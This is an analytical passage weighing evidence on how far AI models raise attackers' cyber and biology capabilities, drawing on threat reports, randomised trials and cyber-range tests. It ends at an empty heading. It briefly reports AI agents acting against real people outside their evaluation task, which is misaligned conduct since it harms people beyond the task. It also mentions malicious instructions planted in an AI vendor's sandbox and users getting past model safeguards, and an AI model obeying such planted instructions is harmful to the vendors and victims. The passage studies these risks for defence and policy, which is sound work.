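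The second episode involved PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October, its developers released patches for two flaws. Otto reports that within days, people had posted hundreds of supposed exploits online. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders still had to check each one while looking for evidence of real attacks.

The PHP case qualifies descriptions of exploit_agent by showing that a system that writes and launches exploits automatically may launch many that fail. But people with a working exploit have good reason to keep it private, so the failure rate among public examples probably overstates how often AI-written exploits fail.

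### How much of the rise in exploitation is due to AI

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. The table uses the monthly averages from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. The last row is calculated by subtraction, on the assumption that every exploited flaw was either a zero-day or an n-day.

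| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

The monthly average of zero-days was about three higher than in 2025, but much of that increase came from August, when Google recorded 22. An average of 11 over eight months implies a total of about 88, which leaves 66 for the other seven months, or roughly nine a month, barely more than in 2025. The August spike could reflect AI, but it could equally reflect a busy attacker or a software company that disclosed several flaws at once. Google warns that both can distort the monthly figures because attackers exploit so few flaws, about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026.

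N-days rose faster, from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers turn patches into exploits. The rise fits that explanation, but the counts don't show how attackers developed the exploits. Monthly disclosures also roughly doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, so attackers had many more flaws to choose from.

AI can also increase exploitation even if the attackers don't use it. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups did so within a week. AI contributed by finding the flaw for the defenders, who then had to disclose it publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities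 More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the modest rise in zero-days. Either models are still much better with known flaws than unknown ones, or attackers are using AI to find large numbers of zero-days and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely. GTG-10007 gives the second explanation some support, because a zero-day in a private collection does not appear in Google's counts until someone uses it and gets caught. At most, these figures suggest that AI probably contributed to the rise in n-days. They do not show how much it contributed, and they provide very little evidence about zero-days.

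### Attacks at someone else's expense

Google considers the cost of the best models and the computing to run them one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers with stolen access avoid that cost. Companies usually connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a long password and also identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at that customer's expense. The activity also looks like the customer's own, so an AI company that detects an attack may trace it to a legitimate business.

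Google calls the abuse of stolen access to AI "LLMJacking". Its incident-response unit, Mandiant, handled several cases in 2026. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. One network of hijacked computers sent millions of requests in about 24 hours. These cases were serious enough for a victim to call in Mandiant, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss.

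Many thieves sell the AI access they steal. Google describes underground shops called "LLM Mixers", and TechRadar reports advertised prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage. Some buyers may only want a cheap chatbot, so a huge bill on a stolen account isn't necessarily evidence of a large attack.

Thieves can often get keys for AI services without breaking in, because companies accidentally leave them in public code, mobile apps and websites. Other thieves steal keys along with other credentials. Google found one server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. In a separate case in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents. In less than six hours, the agents compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other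 organisations and people.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, used stolen keys for an entire month-long campaign, leaving the AI company's customers to pay for the computing. The hacktivist wrote a program to find exposed keys and check that they worked. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, which worked against at least four websites. The hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. The hacktivist also built a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement.

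The ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen access more opportunistically. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack organisations including a French retail chain.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers.

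GTG-50020, the criminal with the unsupervised exploitation system, attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms before targeting AI companies. The criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of these earlier victims and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing sandbox, which exposed the vendor's keys for several AI services, and used those keys for further attacks on the vendor and unrelated targets.

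Over about four days, GTG-50020 used similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies to try to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed. It also says that every stolen key came from its customers' systems, not its own. Anthropic is the only source for both claims and benefits if people believe them, although the thefts from customers are consistent with what Mandiant found elsewhere.

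## How much AI raises attackers' skill and speed

A randomised trial can measure the difference AI makes to volunteers, while investigators of a real attack can only estimate what the attacker would have managed without AI. RAND ran such a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute).

### RAND's trial of people with chatbots

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a completed attack. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not use AI.

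Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. The estimated gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

In a trial of this size, a benefit of 18 percentage points could matter a great deal without being statistically significant. Suppose that half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and that AI raised their completion rate from 40% to 58%. Each group would contain about 39 novices, and the 95% confidence interval for the benefit would run from about −4 to +40 points. The difference in benefit between novices and technical participants is even less certain because both estimates are uncertain, so the trial is only weak evidence that AI helps novices most.

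Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so the groups being compared may differ in skill despite random assignment. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, the average would understate how much it sped up the others.

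AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. That matters for someone who would otherwise have given up, but an attacker must also complete the last step.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and people using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

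A hacking contest provides a larger sample but a less reliable comparison. The security-training company Hack The Box ran a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI-assisted one.

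Those figures suggest that AI helps weaker teams most, but IT Brief New Zealand reports worse outcomes for less-skilled teams that used it. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the contest can't show whether it helps weaker teams most. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and many of them may have barely tried. That would inflate the overall ratio of 3.2 much more than the ratio among the top teams.

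### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

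This is compatible with the trial because carrying out a task is a different kind of help from giving advice. A person using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, understand the answer, run the commands, notice what went wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. A novice can fail at any of these steps even if the chatbot's answers are good. Claude Code runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries again, so its user needs to supply little more than the goal.

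The models had also improved since the trial. RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test the 2025 models as agents and give novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

In at least one case, a model built on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The head start also made this run easier than a fresh attempt, though that hardly changes the overall result.

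Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They did not test this on novices, but the inference is fairly safe because the agent needs so little guidance. The challenges were passive targets with known solutions, so they are weaker evidence that novices could break into a defended company. For unpatched systems with known flaws, however, the retest is better evidence about 2026 than the trial is.

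### Larger simulated networks

AISI tests models on short security tasks and on cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed half of the tasks suited to someone with apprentice-level skills, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need.

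In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The ranges test whether a model can carry out many such tasks in sequence. In "The Last Ones", an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

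| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first three results come from tests AISI reported in May 2026, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview than its April tests did. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones, since six successes against three could easily be luck. The change since then is much too large to be luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, even though it has stronger security than The Last Ones and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. Mathur's *OpenAI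 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs and reports that an infrastructure fault cut one of GPT-6 Astra's runs short.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the agents only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

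Several features made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. However, the models started with no passwords, while most of the ShinyHunters affiliates usually began with a stolen one.

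AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Public users would therefore find it harder than AISI did to get such help, though a refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail.

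In other ways the results may understate what the models can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Each time AISI multiplied the computing available to a model by the same factor, the model's progress rose by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. AISI also thinks a better scaffold or a person steering the agent could improve the Zero Energy results, but it has not measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

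The lack of active defenders is probably the largest gap in this evidence. A security team that notices an intruder can disconnect computers and cancel passwords, which would force an agent to start again or give up. Alias Robotics, a company that promotes its own defensive software, tested this with an automated defender that changed the network during attacks. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. A drop is believable, but the range is very wide and the company benefits from the result.

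AISI has reason to be careful with more realistic tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August 2026 after agents acted against real people outside their task (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

### How far open-weight models lag

Developers can't ban anyone from an open-weight model, so it matters how soon such models catch up with closed ones, whose parameters stay private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by finding the older closed model that each new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases.

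The strongest open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

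Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with similar ability on short tasks, was available in the same month that RAND published the retest. It might still do worse on RAND's challenges, since it fell further behind on long attacks, but the comparison suggests that the barrier RAND measured in 2025 is also falling for people whom no AI company can ban.

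Open-weight models are cheaper as well. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model made less progress on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

The lag between open-weight and closed models may change. AISI's estimate uses closed models released before the large improvements of April 2026, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match those improvements as quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, still used a lag of four to six months to forecast that open-weight models will probably reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027.

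### What 832 banned accounts can and cannot show

AISI's tests measure ability under chosen conditions, while Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts shows what some real attackers asked for. Guru and colleagues summarised the activity of each of the 832 accounts, which were active between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each observation means that an account used Claude for a technique, so the total is not a count of attacks or victims.

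Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, usually malware, and 84% used it to work on ways to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network. During the year, use shifted somewhat from tool-building and phishing toward work that implied the attacker was already inside a network.

Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three elements: how threatening the person seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could do. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such elements, so a zero for one makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has working malware but no known victim still gets a substantial score. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

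An attacker's assessed technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor guide to its score. The GTG-1002 spying group received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled, and that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold let Claude connect the stages of an attack.

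A weak correlation is consistent with AI helping unskilled people do dangerous things, but it has other possible explanations. Anthropic scores attackers largely from their activity on its own services, where it can be hard to separate the user's ability from Claude's. The selection of accounts may also hide a stronger correlation, because highly skilled attackers may have avoided detection and some unskilled ones may have done too little for anyone to classify.

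The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which gives such techniques extra weight, so these accounts would tend to score higher even if they did no more damage than the rest.

The same caution applies to the rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, from 33% to 56%, because better detection of riskier attackers could also raise that share. Suppose 400 riskier attackers and 800 low-risk ones used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic documented a quarter of each group in the first half, the riskier attackers would make up 33% of its sample. If it documented 64% of the riskier group and a quarter of the low-risk group in the second half, the riskier attackers' share would rise to 56% with no change in the attackers. Detection would have to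 improve a great deal to produce the whole rise, so some of it may well be real, but the sample is not enough to determine how much.

Anthropic's data also can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, partly because one person may have several accounts and Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-weight models to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

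### From ability to damage

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Depth seems to mean how far an attack reaches into a victim's systems. The RAND trial measured speed but not scale, which may be where AI makes the most difference to people who already know how to attack. If AI lets someone who succeeds against 10% of targets attack 30 organisations in the time that three used to take, the expected damage rises tenfold, from 0.3 victims to three. A trial that gave each participant one target would find no uplift in this case.

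However, more attempts do not automatically lead to more damage, because an attacker still has to get in. In the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services. AISI's earlier ranges start after the attacker has got in, and on Zero Energy the router error let the models skip part of getting in. Scores on these ranges are therefore better evidence about what happens once an attacker is inside than about how many attackers will get in.

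Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a technology official at the NCSC, thinks the Zero Energy result neither proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor shows that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK company networks on their own. This seems a fair reading of the test, since a simulated network without defenders is unrealistic for a bank but fairly realistic for a small firm with nobody watching its network at night.

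Some real-world figures now suggest the same. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The article does not give the numbers, so the earlier total may have been small. Victims and investigators may also have become quicker to identify AI, particularly after a widely reported attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. For comparison, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds in the year to August and classed 80 of them as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

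### What defenders gain from the same models

Network owners can use models that find ways into a network to learn what they need to fix. AISI has used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems, as it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The security company Palo Alto Networks tested its own products with AI and found 75 problems, which it grouped into 26 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* describes this as far above the company's normal monthly rate. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and had early access to the models, so it has an interest in publicising such results, but it also had to admit to flaws in its own software.

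*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, gives an economic reason to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. The strongest AI is expensive to run. Defenders have to use it to examine everything an attacker might target, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part. This is less worrying for a small network, because at Zero Energy's cost of $168 per test, a company could afford to test its own systems many times. It remains a serious problem for an organisation with thousands of servers and decades of old software.

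A software maker can protect everyone who uses its product by issuing a single fix, an advantage its customers lack. Guru and colleagues expect AI to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because developers will find flaws before they release new code. They also expect a difficult transition. As the BeyondTrust case showed, attackers can start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure.

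How quickly customers install fixes may therefore matter more than how many flaws defenders find. AISI sees the months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot patch or monitor. Following this advice will be hardest for industrial operators and others with old equipment, some of which cannot support modern security controls.

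## What trials show about AI and biological weapons skills

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, because every step happens on a computer. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work in a laboratory, and a chatbot can only tell somebody how to do it. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. For example, a trained person can see that cells look unhealthy without being able to say exactly what looks wrong.

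Most tests of AI models measure only knowledge that people can put into words. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. That result did not show whether a novice using o3 could do the work. A test question describes the problem in an expert's vocabulary, but a novice in a laboratory first has to notice the problem and describe it, as the novices with chatbots did in RAND's hacking trial.

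Early studies of human users mostly tested planning on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over the internet alone. RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI. In 2025, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category. But all of these models are now obsolete, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants.

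### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested physical work directly. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

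The tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the stages separate, so nobody could make anything dangerous. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

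The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The success rates for individual tasks in this table are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

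| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 14 (−2 to 28) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

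Every interval includes zero. The best result for AI was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 grew cells with AI and 40 of 64 did so without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this result is weaker evidence than the same P value from a single test.

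### What nine completions can show

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, or about 45 people in total. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%, respectively. Only nine people finished. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%.

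With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The researchers also calculated how likely the trial was to detect benefits of two particular sizes:

| If AI had really | Completion rate with AI | Chance that the trial would detect it |
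|---|---|---|
| Doubled the odds of finishing | 12.3% | 36% |
| Tripled the odds of finishing | 17.4% | 73% |

In the internet group, five novices finished and 71 did not, a completion rate of 6.6% and odds of 0.070. Doubling those odds to 0.141 gives a completion rate of 12.3%. So if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

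The trial rules out the benefit that the researchers had planned for when it is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. They expected a gain of 21.6 percentage points, far above the upper limit of 7 points. They also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by about 2.1, which is within the interval for the ratio. The ratio may matter more for judging risk, since a small group of capable people could do a great deal of harm.

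Because so few people finished, the researchers also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter summary, gives the count as 16 out of 17.) These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has usually passed the four before it, so a group that leads early tends to lead at every later step. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

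Another statistical model, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Together, the two models suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than not. It is less clear that the AI group would have finished more often with more time. In the DNA task, the AI group led at every step except the last.

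### Why AI did not help more

One explanation for the weak result is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. Consistent with this, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text describes badly. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task many people had assumed would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

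Far more people failed to assemble DNA, and the models often contributed by recommending the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

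*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often.

This makes the trial a poor guide to current models. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, novices with a 2026 model would probably do better than the trial's participants did, whereas a better chatbot would change little if the main obstacle had been poor manual skill. Nobody can calculate the improvement from the accuracy of the advice alone, because people can still fail after receiving good advice.

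The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an easy way to ask what has gone wrong. Those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

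The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. None of the models had safety classifiers enabled, so blocking by classifiers can't explain the result. Members of the public using the same models with classifiers might have received less help.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be, because it supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the tasks. Completing the core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project, let alone make a weapon. But the participants worked alone and could not study between sessions, restrictions that would not apply to a determined group.

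### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The problems ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, each under just one of these conditions. The AI models were much the same as those in the laboratory trial.

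Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which fits these accuracies and is how the paper labels the confidence interval. If it were a ratio of accuracies, a 5% baseline would have risen to almost 21%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer without AI | 5 ÷ 95 | 0.053 |
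| Odds of a correct answer with AI | 17 ÷ 83 | 0.205 |
| Odds ratio | 0.205 ÷ 0.053 | 3.9 |
| Ratio of accuracies | 17% ÷ 5% | 3.4 |
| Percentage-point difference | 17% − 5% | 12 points |

Rounding explains the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. If the accuracy without AI was 4.8%, for instance, an odds ratio of 4.16 would put the accuracy with AI at 17.3%, which is 3.6 times as high. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats 4.16 as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

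The mistake makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is, but the effect is still large. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which means accuracy would rise from 5% without AI to between 12% and 27% with it.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2%. However, the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

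AI did not help on every task. On the longest one, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key research paper at the start, so no one had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

### When the models beat their users

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who could use it. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared several models, but a novice often can't tell which answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. RAND's hacking challenges showed a similar pattern, though the agent there ran newer models than the volunteers used.

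One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues think people add more on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for the test early. I would not put much weight on the exception because of this.

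The study has other weaknesses. The written tests had more than 200 questions but relied on the same ten people, so the results may depend on who those people were. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist without AI.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from participants' written comments, which a language model sorted into categories. It counts everyone who did not mention such difficulty, including people who may not have thought to write about it. About a quarter of participants with AI mentioned a refusal. The safeguards did not stop most people from getting help with the test questions, but many of those questions were about ordinary biology, which the models had no strong reason to refuse.

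### Why the two studies can both be right

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so newer AI can't explain why one found a large benefit and the other did not. The biggest difference is what counted as success. Participants in the computer study earned credit for a correct answer, while those in the laboratory had to make a long series of correct decisions and carry them out. Even with AI, novices were wrong more than four times out of five on the computer study's hard questions. People relying on such advice could easily fail at some step in a long workflow, even if they are much better informed than they would be without AI.

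*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, describes an important case that neither tested, in which a novice might plan an experiment with AI and then have trained staff or a commercial robotic laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the manual difficulty and make the results of the computer study more relevant.

There is already some evidence that AI can work with laboratory robots. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that all the AI agents they tested beat the median expert on three kinds of computer-based biology task. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability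 to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's suggestions made one laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient.

These results weaken the argument that AI will always need a skilled person to do the physical work. They don't show how much AI would help a novice, because professionals set up the laboratories and chose the goals. A commercial laboratory might also refuse a dangerous order, and none of these experiments tested that safeguard.

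### Evidence from newer models

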